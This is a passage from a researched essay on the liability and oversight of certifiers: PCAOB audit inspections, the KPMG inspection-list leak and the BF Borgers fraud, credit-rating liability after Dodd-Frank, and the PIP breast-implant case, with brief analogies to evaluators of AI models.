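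The profession's trade association used to set auditing standards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (GovInfo) gave the PCAOB power over standards for auditing, quality control, ethics and independence. It also required the board to make firms keep their working papers for at least seven years, in enough detail to support their conclusions. Inspectors generally assume that a test was not done if they find no record of it.

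Section 104 (GovInfo, *Inspections of registered public accounting firms*) requires the board to inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. The board chooses which audits to examine, from different offices and partners. Unlike the old peer reviewers, it may choose audits that are the subject of a lawsuit, as Congress specified (Justia).

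A former PCAOB board member, writing for the Cato Institute, reports that the board's inspectors examined 930 audits at 232 firms in 2024. More than 8,400 public companies pay fees to the board, so if each has one audit a year, inspectors saw about one in nine. According to the PCAOB, they read only portions of each audit. A one-in-nine chance of inspection would not deter the evaluator with $2 million to gain and $10 million to lose. But the sample is not random, and an auditor with a large or visibly risky client should expect a higher chance of inspection.

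### Findings the public never sees

After reading the papers and questioning the audit team, inspectors send the firm written criticisms, and the firm replies. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the board, explains the later stages in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to contest it before the board. Once the board approves the final version, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review the findings. The SEC can decline, and is supposed to overturn a finding only if it was arbitrary and capricious, which is hard to show.

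The board then publishes its findings on individual audits. The most serious go into Part I.A of the report, which covers audits where the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The accounts may still have been right. If an auditor accepts a client's word that a warehouse holds $40 million of goods, the goods are probably there, but the audit gives investors no more assurance than the client's word did. The board leaves out the client's name, so an investor who reads that a firm signed five opinions without enough evidence cannot tell from the report whether any of them concerned a company whose shares they own.

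Part II of the inspection report contains criticisms of a firm's quality control, which includes how it trains and supervises staff, accepts clients and reviews its own work. Under *15 USC 7214* (OpenJurist), the board may not publish these criticisms if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives the firm a good reason to fix the problems, since doing so keeps them private. Publishing the criticisms immediately would remove that incentive. Meanwhile, clients and investors continue to rely on the firm without knowing what the inspectors found.

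Deloitte was the first of the Big Four accounting firms (the others are EY, KPMG and PwC) to have criticisms of its quality control made public this way. The board released them in October 2011, from a report it had issued in May 2008. In its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the PCAOB cautioned that such a release reflects only its judgment of whether the firm did enough about those criticisms in those 12 months. It does not mean that the firm's quality control is worse than its competitors' or that the firm has done nothing since.

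A broader rule in section 105 of the act keeps confidential whatever the board's staff collect or write for an inspection or investigation. Private litigants cannot obtain this material or use it in court, and it is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The board may share it with the SEC, the Justice Department and state regulators.

The rule is hardest on investors who sue an auditor for fraud. An inspector's comments may contain the facts they need for their complaint, but they are not allowed to see those comments. If the court lets the suit proceed without them, the investors can ask the firm for its original working papers, though not for the inspector's opinion of them. The working papers do not become secret because an inspector has read them.

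There are decent reasons for the secrecy. Firms would tell inspectors as little as possible if every answer could become evidence in a lawsuit, and the files contain clients' confidential information. An AI evaluator would have similar worries about disclosing its test questions. But the secrecy means investors have to trust the inspectors much as they trust the auditor, based on a summary.

Disciplinary investigations and proceedings are also confidential until the board settles or otherwise finishes them, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. A firm that fights the charges can therefore keep signing audit opinions for years without investors knowing about them.

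### Fines and lost registrations

From 2002 to the end of 2025, the board completed 538 enforcement actions and imposed $112 million in penalties, by Cornerstone's count. About three quarters of that money came during Erica Williams's three and a half years as chair, which began in January 2022. Over the whole period, the median penalty for a firm in a case about audit work was $20,000. The largest fine in recent years was the $25 million that KPMG's Dutch firm paid in 2024 after hundreds of its staff cheated on internal training tests.

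In 2025 the board disciplined 27 firms over audit work and fined all of them. The median fine was $175,000. Two firms lost their registration permanently and three lost it temporarily. The board also disciplined 12 individuals and barred three of them for life from auditing listed companies or brokers.

Most bad inspection results do not lead to disciplinary action. In the 2024 inspections, 20% of the Big Four audits had Part I.A deficiencies, according to Kramer's figures on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. At 64 audits a firm, the number inspectors tested in the following cycle, that would be about fifty deficient audits. In the same year the board completed 40 cases about audit work, against firms of every size in the United States and abroad. Cases take years, so these are not the same audits, but the comparison gives a rough idea of the proportion. Usually the consequences of a deficient audit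 for the firm are a line in a public report and more work.

The PCAOB's threat to revoke a registration is also much weaker against a large firm than a small one. The Big Four's audit clients make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. After Andersen disappeared, its clients could move to one of the four remaining large firms, though many complained about the choice. If the PCAOB shut down one of those four, thousands of companies would have to find an auditor among the other three, some of which could not audit a given company because they already do consulting for it. The partners of a Big Four firm can reasonably guess that the board would look for almost any alternative to revocation.

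### Whether inspections improved anything

Investors' reactions to profit announcements offer one way to find out whether they trust audited accounts more than before. When a company reports higher profits than investors expected, its shares usually rise, and they should rise further if investors believe the figure. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared these reactions before and after the new oversight began. In simplified form, their test is

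R = a + bU + cUI

R is the return on the shares around the announcement, and U is the earnings surprise as a percentage of the share price. I is 1 if the new regime already covered the company's audit and 0 if it did not. With invented values of 3 for b and 0.5 for c, a surprise of 1% adds 3% to the share price without oversight and 3.5% with it.

They found that c was positive, meaning investors responded more strongly once oversight began. Trading after companies filed their annual reports also increased. Companies came under the new regime at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, who audited them and when inspectors first inspected that auditor. The researchers could therefore compare companies inside and outside the regime in the same months, which makes it less likely that a general recovery of confidence after Enron explains the results.

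The study measures investors' belief, which might have risen because they expected audits to improve, whether or not audits did. Sarbanes-Oxley also brought other changes in the same few years, such as requiring chief executives to certify the accounts. The staggered timing helps separate out the effects of these changes but may not do so entirely, because some of them also reached different companies at different dates.

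DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. On average, those who left had worse records than those who stayed, and their clients' new auditors were more willing than the old ones to warn that a company might fail. Some weak auditors seem to have given up their listed clients to avoid inspection.

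Foreign auditors provide a comparison group for studying the effects of inspection. A foreign company that sells shares in the United States may use an auditor from its own country. That auditor must register with the PCAOB, but for years some governments, including China's and several in Europe, did not let PCAOB inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect issued more going-concern warnings and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of profit manipulation. But governments did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, so these differences may have other causes. For example, a country that admits US inspectors may be tightening its own supervision at the same time.

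*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2020) examined companies that were outside the PCAOB's authority because they had no US listing, but that shared an auditor with a company that did. After the PCAOB inspected the auditor, these companies raised more outside finance and invested more, even though inspectors had not looked at their own audits. The auditor may have improved its work for every client, or lenders may have trusted it more. Earlier, Aobdia and Shroff found that foreign auditors gained about 4 to 6% in market share after the PCAOB published their inspection reports, which suggests that some clients read them.

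This evidence doesn't separate the effects of inspectors reading the working papers, publication of the results, and fear of discipline, because auditors became subject to all three together. The distinction matters a great deal for secret AI tests, where inspection would have to be confidential. Such inspection could improve evaluators' work if auditors improved because someone competent was reading their files, but it would do much less if they improved because clients and investors read the reports.

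### Leaked lists and invented papers

Inspectors review a small share of a firm's audits, and they can infer something about the rest only if the firm cannot tell which audits they will choose. KPMG was doing badly in its inspections in the mid-2010s, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Contacts still at the board later gave KPMG lists of audits about to be inspected. When the 2016 list arrived, KPMG had already signed its opinions on those audits, but auditors at the time had 45 days to finish assembling their papers. Senior partners had the chosen audits rechecked and the papers improved before the deadline.

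An audit firm that learns in advance which of its audits will be inspected can improve those and ignore the rest, which makes the whole firm look better in the published results. KPMG obtained this information through staff who had moved there from the inspecting body. It reported the leak to the authorities in 2017 after someone inside the firm raised it, and the SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. The fine also covered the sharing of answers to internal training exams among its auditors. An evaluator's secret test questions could leak in the same way, through staff who move to a developer.

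In May 2024 the SEC found that BF Borgers, a small audit firm in Colorado, had been fabricating its working papers. Staff copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The SEC looked at more than 1,500 filings by 369 clients between January 2021 and June 2023, and concluded that the firm's work fell short of PCAOB standards in at least three quarters of them. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million, and both accepted a permanent ban from SEC work. The firm's clients had to find new auditors and pay for many of the old audits again.

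PCAOB inspectors had published findings of deficient audits at BF Borgers, yet the firm went on gaining clients. Many were tiny companies that needed an audit opinion to stay listed and probably cared mostly about the price. Publishing such findings hurts an auditor only if its clients, or the people who buy the clients' shares, want a good auditor. The SEC eventually closed the firm with a ban, which took effect at once because BF Borgers settled. A firm that contests a PCAOB penalty can ask the SEC to review it, which suspends the penalty until the SEC decides otherwise. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, a board member said that this limits the board's ability to get "bad actors off the street quickly", and that some cases would be better left to the SEC.

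### The attempt to abolish the board

In May 2025 Republicans on a House committee voted to close the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The House passed the measure as part of a much larger budget bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian struck it out, as CFO Brew reported in *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB*. In July Williams resigned at the request of the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins. The board completed 28 cases about audit work that year before Williams left and five in the remaining five months. Less than 2% of the year's fines in such cases came after the departure.

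The SEC then replaced most of the board. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* lists Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, as chair, and Mark Calabria, Kyle Hauptman and Steven Laughton as new members. George Botic, the previous acting chair, stayed on the board. The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025), and the chair's salary fell by 52%. Reuters reported in *Wall Street accounting watchdog sees 9% funding cut 2026, SEC says* (2026) that Atkins called the mission crucial while approving the cut. The board has adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026). In August 2026 it announced plans to close its Office of the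 Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

The former board member who wrote for the Cato Institute wants Congress to move the board's duties into the SEC within three years. One complaint is that the board collects fees from every listed company and its budget grew by 40% over four years, with the SEC approving each increase. Another is that inspectors punish missing paperwork even when the auditor reached the right answer, so recorded deficiencies rose while fewer companies had to correct their accounts. The former member also calculates that 27% of enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor matters such as late forms.

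The complaint about paperwork has something to it. RSM, a mid-sized accounting firm, has also asked the board to concentrate on auditors' judgment over "documentation formalities", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). But corrected accounts are a poor measure of how many were wrong, since somebody has to find the error first, and documentation is the only thing that lets an inspector tell a careful audit from a lucky one. The minor cases brought in just 6% of the fines. As for the cost, Logothetis puts the value of the US stock market at about $75 trillion, so the 2026 budget comes to less than $5 for every $1 million of shares. (That leaves out what firms spend on complying, which must be far more.)

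Botic argued in December 2025 that investors would be worse off without the board's inspections, its standards and the disclosures it requires from auditors. Research on inspections gives that argument some support, but it does not settle whether the same inspectors would do the job worse inside the SEC. A separate board has its own budget and staff, which the SEC cannot easily divert to other priorities, but the events of 2025 suggest that the board has little protection if the SEC wants it to change direction.

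### Inspecting the firm instead of the audit

The strategic plan the board adopted in November 2026 would change the main focus of inspections. Inspectors now review a selection of audits and infer from them how well the firm controls its work. In a March 2026 speech, *Chairman Logothetis Statement on PCAOB Strategic Priorities*, Logothetis proposed starting with the firm's quality control and using individual audits to check that it works in practice. The former board member at Cato had asked for much the same change, and many audit firms support it.

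Logothetis argues that bad audits usually come from bad systems. At Andersen, somebody often knew the right answer but could not get the firm to act on it. Marcum, an accounting firm that took on hundreds of new shell companies as clients during a boom in 2020 and 2021, grew faster than its capacity to supervise the work. An inspector learns more by noticing that Marcum has too few experienced staff, which affects all its clients, than by reading one client's poor audit.

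BF Borgers, however, invented planning meetings, and a firm that does that can also invent a quality-control manual. An inspector has to open the audit files to detect this. Logothetis has promised to keep a baseline of ordinary file reviews and to make the choice of files harder to predict, which would also help prevent a repeat of the KPMG case. How many files inspectors will open is still undecided.

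By focusing inspections on quality control, the plan could also keep more findings from the public. The board must keep criticisms of quality control confidential for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems. Logothetis says he does not intend to hide findings and expects reports to become clearer. PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) also says the board will revise how it reports on firms' fixes, but it cannot publish the criticisms themselves unless the law changes.

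The PCAOB adopted a new quality-control standard, QC 1000, in 2024. In June 2026 it proposed dropping some of the requirements, including one that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC gave final approval to a less strict version in November, and the standard takes effect on December 15, 2026 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

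The board plans to focus enforcement on misconduct that does demonstrable financial harm. It may therefore overlook auditors who skip required work but have not yet caused such harm. The board has divided its enforcement staff into five units, which Umesh (2026) describes in *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*. One handles signs of fraud, and others cover the largest firms, smaller firms and foreign firms. The fifth will look at the risks of auditing with "superintelligence", the Trump administration's word for AI in general.

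### The results of August 2026

The first Big Four inspection reports under the new leadership, published in August 2026, showed Part I.A deficiencies in 8% of audits in the 2025 inspections, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2022 and 2023. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. Kramer, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that chance alone would produce a fall like EY's about once in 6,000 times.

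That calculation makes luck a poor explanation, but it assumes that inspectors chose and judged audits the same way in both years. The firms may really have improved, as they had in the two previous years. Inspectors may also have picked easier audits or applied a gentler standard. Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that the staff had proposed. The reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated May, PwC's June and EY's late July, whereas all four had the same date the year before. A firm that contested its draft would cause such a delay. The chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for EY, and Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

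Kramer admits that this is speculation. A staff report in October found that audits had improved across a broad range of firms. That makes special treatment for the Big Four a little less likely, but it is equally consistent with a general relaxation of inspections. An auditor's clients can ask it for the draft inspection report and compare it with the published one, because the law does not stop a firm from showing its own results to the directors who oversee the client's audit. Congress could probably demand the drafts too, but investors cannot. If the board did remove findings, section 105 would bar it from telling investors.

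## Credit rating agencies after Congress exposed them to liability in 2010

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, given as a grade from AAA down to D, for default. Like an audit report, it usually comes from a private firm that the borrower pays, and strangers rely on it. But auditors report mainly on a year that has ended, while a rating is a forecast, which can be wrong even when it is made carefully. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis, tried to make rating agencies legally accountable for their ratings, much as auditors are for their opinions.

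### Opinions as protected speech

Rating agencies used to sell their reports to investors. They began charging borrowers in 1974, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share reports without paying, according to *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015). Investors could see the rating but not all the evidence behind it. From 2000, an SEC rule stopped companies from giving inside information to selected outsiders, with an exception for agencies that published their ratings. Dodd-Frank removed the exception, but the agencies argued that this would hardly affect their access to inside information, according to *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (2017) on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

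When investors sued, the agencies argued that the First Amendment protected ratings as opinions, like newspaper editorials. Investors would then have to prove that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and most suits failed before trial. The big agencies had rated Enron a safe investment until four days before its bankruptcy, and a federal judge later dismissed a negligence claim over those ratings, partly on free-speech grounds.

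The defence was weaker for the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008, which banks had often sold privately to a few large investors. In 2009 a federal judge in New York let Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's fraud claim go ahead, reasoning that an agency is not addressing the public when it gives its rating to a select group. The parties settled in 2013, so no jury decided the claim.

### Ford Credit and the missing consent

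Section 11, which lets buyers of newly issued securities sue the auditor, also covers other experts, but only if they consent to being named in the registration statement. For years SEC Rule 436(g) exempted ratings from the major agencies, so a company could print its rating in the statement without the agency's consent, and the agency was not liable as an expert.

Dodd-Frank repealed the exemption on July 22, 2010. A company now needed the agency's consent to print a rating, and an agency that consented accepted liability under section 11 (Chapman and Cutler, *Repeal of Rule 436(g)*, 2013). The agencies refused to consent.

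Ordinary corporate borrowers could leave the rating out, and investors could look it up elsewhere. Sellers of asset-backed securities (bonds repaid from a pool of loans) did not have that option. If a sale depended on the securities getting a certain rating, another SEC rule required the seller to disclose that condition, and therefore the rating, in the prospectus, even without permission to include it.

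That week Ford's lending arm was about to sell $1.08 billion of securities backed by car loans. It reportedly pulled the sale on Wednesday, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. The exemption ended on Thursday. That day, SEC staff sent Ford a no-action letter promising not to recommend enforcement against sellers of asset-backed securities who left the ratings out, and Ford then went ahead with the sale.

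The promise was due to expire in January 2011. In November 2010 the agencies were still refusing, and SEC staff extended the promise "pending further notice" in a second letter, SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010). According to Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal*, the head of the industry's trade association said the entire public securitization market would otherwise have closed.

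An auditor who refuses consent loses the client, because a company cannot sell shares to the public without audited accounts. The rating agencies could refuse and still sell their ratings, because investors wanted them whether or not they appeared in the prospectus. Refusing therefore lost the agencies very little business, and the SEC gave way before they could lose more.

Massachusetts Attorney General Martha Coakley objected that a no-action letter only states enforcement policy and does not change what the law requires. She was right, but that does not help investors sue a rating agency that never consented. The second letter was still in force in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform (2022), a campaign group, and nine other signatories asked the SEC to withdraw it. There is no sign that the SEC has done so since. When the SEC asked for comments on its asset-backed rules in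 the Federal Register (2025), it was looking for ways to make public offerings easier, and withdrawing the letter would make them harder. The relief therefore appears to remain in force in December 2026, sixteen years after SEC staff introduced it as a transition measure.

### Lower ratings that told investors less

Other parts of Dodd-Frank were harder to avoid. Investors suing an agency for securities fraud now had to show only that it knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation or to check the facts with someone else. The SEC also gained the power to suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings of that class were inaccurate.

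Dimitrov, Palia and Tang tested two predictions about how agencies would respond to the threat of lawsuits. Agencies might do better research and produce more accurate ratings. Or they might lower all their ratings, because investors sue over high ratings on bonds that default but almost never over low ratings on bonds that pay. The second prediction draws on a model by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an adviser afraid of seeming biased gives the safe answer regardless of the evidence, so the listener learns nothing.

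Dimitrov and colleagues studied 26,625 rating announcements on US corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012, of which 8,019 came after the act. They excluded banks and other financial companies. After adjusting for each company's size, debts, profits and share-price volatility, they found that the odds of a junk rating (BB+ or lower, which is below investment grade) were 1.19 times as high after the act as before. The odds of a "false warning", a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. For a bond with the average earlier chance of 45%, the chance of a false warning would rise to about 60%.

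Investors also reacted less to bad news from the agencies. A downgrade reduced a bond's price by an average of 1.02% before the act and 0.65% afterwards. The fall in the issuer's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%, although that difference is statistically weaker. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

Suppose an agency downgrades 100 bonds and 20 default. If it then downgrades another 60 as a precaution and only one of those defaults, the default rate among downgraded bonds falls from 20% to 13%. An investor who knows this has less reason to sell after a downgrade, even though the analysts know as much as before.

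The effects appeared mainly in industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three big agencies, had little business. Moody's and S&P faced less competition there and had more future income to protect. In those industries the odds of a junk rating were 2.27 times as high after the act as before, while ratings in other industries did not change significantly. This difference is the study's best evidence that fear of losing future income drove the change.

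### Objections to the study

The main difficulty is that Dodd-Frank applied to all the agencies at once, which left no untreated group for comparison. It also took effect just as the economy was recovering, so the findings depend on the adjustments for company health. In the raw data, ratings improved and false warnings fell from 45% to 39%. Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to healthier companies, and they obtained similar results after adding controls for the wider economy. They also found that ratings became stricter after the 2001 recession, but not especially where Fitch was weak.

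That makes the business cycle a less likely explanation, but the agencies may still have been reacting to the damage the crisis did to their reputations. That damage gave them reason to be strict with or without a new law, particularly where they had the most income to protect. The results get stronger as the assumed starting date moves from the bill's first version in July 2009 to its passage a year later, but a slow reaction to the crisis might produce the same pattern.

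Another weakness is that the false-warning result largely repeats the finding that ratings were lower. Most junk bonds do not default in any given year, and a BB rating does not predict default, so nearly every junk rating counts as a false warning. The results were similar when the study allowed two years for a default and counted only grades of B+ or below, but most bonds with those grades do not default within two years either.

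The market reactions are better evidence that ratings became less informative, but other parts of the act could explain them. Agencies may have had less inside information once they lost their exception to the disclosure rule. *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on the Informational Content* starts from that hypothesis and predicts that the agencies would disagree with one another more. Congress also told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. If a downgrade no longer forces some investors to sell, it should move prices less even if it is just as informative.

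Evidence on companies with split ratings fits this second explanation. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that after the act, companies near the junk boundary were less likely to buy a third rating, typically from Fitch. It also found that when Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a company's debt was junk, a third rating had a much weaker effect on borrowing costs than before. Third ratings had become less informative, but this was a good sign because companies had less to gain from shopping for a favourable grade.

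The scandal centered on mortgage securities, and Dimitrov and colleagues note that their findings on corporate bonds may not apply to them. The mortgage securities market had changed too much after 2008 for a similar comparison. The act might have made ratings of those securities more honest while making ratings of ordinary companies too harsh. Harsh ratings can also do harm. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found that low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment after the act compared with similar unrated ones.

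The agencies probably became more cautious about corporate bonds, but it is much less certain that the new liability was the reason.

### A volatility figure nobody checked

Thirteen local councils in Australia won damages for a careless rating. In 2006 they began buying notes that the bank ABN Amro had designed and S&P had rated AAA. The notes were a ten-year bet, magnified up to fifteen times, on two indexes of the cost of insuring corporate debt. The councils lost more than 90% of their money when the notes collapsed in October 2008.

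To get an AAA rating, the notes had to default in fewer than 0.728% of simulated futures. ABN Amro employed two former S&P staff and knew roughly how S&P would run the simulation. According to the trial judge's summary in the Federal Court of Australia's *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), the bank told S&P in writing five times that the indexes' average volatility had been 15%. It had been about 28%, which S&P could easily have worked out but didn't. S&P also assumed that another input, the average cost of the insurance, would stay low for one year, and the notes would have failed the test if it had assumed two.

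By the time it rated the notes the councils bought, S&P had decided that 15% was too low and it should use 25%. It still rated them AAA, without running the simulation, because they were a copy of an earlier issue. One of its senior analysts wrote that the ratings "had nothing to do with the model".

The expert witnesses agreed that a competent agency could model the notes in many ways but had to test both normal and unusually bad conditions. Because S&P had not met that minimum, the judge did not have to decide which forecasting method was right.

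On appeal in 2014, S&P accepted that the rating was flawed but argued that it owed no duty of care to investors whose identities it did not know. It said that such a duty would turn predictions into guarantees. The appeal court disagreed (Clarke and Edwards 2014, *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*). S&P knew the size of the issue and the minimum purchase, so it could work out that there would be at most 80 original investors. The court also treated the investors' inability to reproduce or second-guess the rating as a reason to protect them, whereas the California court in *Bily* had expected lenders and investors to look after themselves.

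Clarke and Edwards, lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills, doubted that an English court would follow the decision and worried that it would encourage investors to rely on ratings without doing their own research. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015), the trial judgment was believed to be the first against a rating agency for negligence or misleading conduct. Under the trial judge's division of the losses, S&P's share was roughly A$14 million before interest.

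### The American settlement

S&P paid far more in the United States, where it agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle suits by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of mortgage securities. That is about twelve times the total penalties the PCAOB had imposed on auditors by the end of 2025.

The government alleged that S&P had lied about its own conduct by promising investors that business relationships did not affect its ratings. The case therefore did not depend on showing that a careful agency would have forecast the housing crash. The ratings dated from 2004 to 2007, so the case did not rely on Dodd-Frank's new liability rules either. In an agreed statement of facts, S&P acknowledged that it had timed updates to one of its models partly according to how they would affect its dealings with issuers. It also acknowledged that in 2007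 it had continued to issue and confirm positive ratings without allowing for downgrades it expected. S&P agreed to retract its earlier claim that the government was punishing it for downgrading US debt in 2011.

PBS reported that S&P did not have to admit wrongdoing. Half the money was a federal penalty and the rest went to the states and the District of Columbia, so the payment was closer to a fine than to compensation for investors. Americans for Financial Reform complained in its 2022 letter that the agencies had largely escaped investors' lawsuits, while banks had paid an estimated $250 billion in related litigation since 2009.

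### Care, caution or refusal

Suppose an agency is deciding whether to give a borderline bond the higher of two grades. The higher grade pleases the borrower and is worth F in future fees. If d is the chance that the bond defaults, h the chance that a court then holds the agency liable, and L the damages, the higher grade pays when

F > d × h × L

With F at $100,000, h at 25% and L at $20 million, the agency gains by giving the higher grade to any bond with less than a 2% chance of default. If a new law doubles h to 50%, the limit falls to 1%. Bonds with a default chance between 1% and 2% then get the lower grade, though nothing about them has changed. Some of these lower grades may be an improvement if fees had been pushing grades too high. But if the agency can be sued only for grades that are too high, no amount of liability will stop it from grading too low.

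Better research helps the agency if it reduces h. If thorough work would cut h from 50% to 5%, the agency could safely give the higher grade to bonds with up to a 10% chance of default, and would have good reason to do the work. But care protects the agency only if courts can tell it from carelessness, as the *Bily* court warned about auditors, and that is harder with a forecast. Auditors can point to detailed written standards, while the notes S&P rated were new and had no standard method. The councils won because S&P had skipped a simple check and its own staff had criticised the rating in writing. An agency that had checked its figures and chosen a defensible model would be harder to judge. If careful work offers little protection, the agency does better to grade low or, as in 2010, to withhold its consent.

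Methods for testing dangerous capabilities in AI models are also new and disputed. An evaluator who is liable only for missed dangers could protect itself by rating every model dangerous, but readers would learn nothing from its reports. It could also certify only what it observed, such as that a model failed 48 of 50 tasks under stated conditions. A court could check that statement against the working papers, but a hospital deciding whether to install the model would still have to predict for itself whether the model would be dangerous in use.

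## Safety certifiers in court over breast implants and a mine dam

Someone physically injured usually has an easier claim against a careless certifier than someone who loses money. Most legal systems protect people's bodies more fully than their savings, and the injured are a smaller class than the indeterminate one whose claims Cardozo feared.

### Duties to people who get hurt

In the United States, the main rule for inspectors is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Kansas has adopted and which the Kansas Court of Appeals quotes in *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*. It applies to anyone who takes on a service for a client, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person. A provider whose careless work leads to physical harm is liable to that person if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that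 the client owed that person, or if the harm happened because the client or that person relied on the service. The 2012 revision, which the blog post *Torts inspection by liability insurer* (2014) reproduces, keeps all three conditions.

Suppose a factory pays an inspector to check its boiler every year. The inspector misses a cracked weld, and the boiler explodes and injures a worker. The inspector did not make the weld any weaker, so the first condition is probably not met. But if the factory stopped doing its own checks because it trusted the inspector's, the third condition is met, even if the worker had never heard of the inspector. Ultramares, by contrast, could not sue the accountants for negligence even though it had their certificate.

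In *Peredia v. HR Mobile Services* (2018), the California Court of Appeal applied section 324A to a safety consultant working for an employer. According to the law firm Severson, the consultant can owe the employer's workers a duty of care even without taking over all of the employer's safety obligations.

An older case from the California Court of Appeal, *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), is closer to certification. A woman bought shoes carrying the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine. She slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. The magazine promised readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones", and Hearst charged for both the advertising and the seal. Her complaint alleged that Hearst had either never tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

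The trial court dismissed her claims against Hearst, but the appeal court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation. It held that Hearst had lent its reputation to help sell the shoes and so owed the public ordinary care in issuing the seal, even though she had no contract with Hearst and the seal promised only a replacement or refund. Hearst also argued that "good ones" was just an opinion, much as the rating agencies did later. The judges answered that Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested examiner with superior knowledge, and that someone in that position can be liable for a careless opinion.

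The court refused to go further and make Hearst liable without proof of carelessness. The seal implied at most that Hearst had tested samples, and an endorser who tests samples should not have to pay for one pair of shoes with a manufacturing defect. The court was deciding only whether the complaint could proceed, so Hearst could still argue at trial that everyone knows new soles are slippery.

Few decisions have followed *Hanberry*. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal called it the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine, and did not extend it. *Hanberry* also does not help plaintiffs who have only lost money. In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms* (2021), a shopper complained that chickens had been falsely certified as humanely raised. As Severson explains, the shopper had no physical injury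 and so had to rely on section 552, the narrower rule that lenders use against auditors.

The distinction could produce odd results for AI. If an evaluator carelessly passes a diagnostic model, a patient injured by the model's mistake might have a claim under section 324A, while the hospital that wasted $2 million on the model might not.

### Thirteen audits of PIP

The largest test of a safety certifier's liability has been in Europe, over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP sold nearly a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* puts the number of women affected at 400,000, mostly in Latin America. The approved design used a medical silicone gel from the manufacturer Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel of its own.

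In the EU, an implant manufacturer hires a notified body instead of seeking a government agency's approval before sale, and may then put the CE mark on its product. A notified body is usually a private company that a member state has authorised to check products against EU law. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV reviewed PIP's quality system, which covered design, manufacture and final checks, and from 2004 also the design file for the silicone implants. It visited the factory thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010 and found no breach of the rules.

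TÜV announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel before the auditors came. According to the commercial court in Toulon, where many of the women sued, TÜV never took an implant from the production line to analyse its contents. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation that month, which left TÜV as the obvious defendant with money to pay damages.

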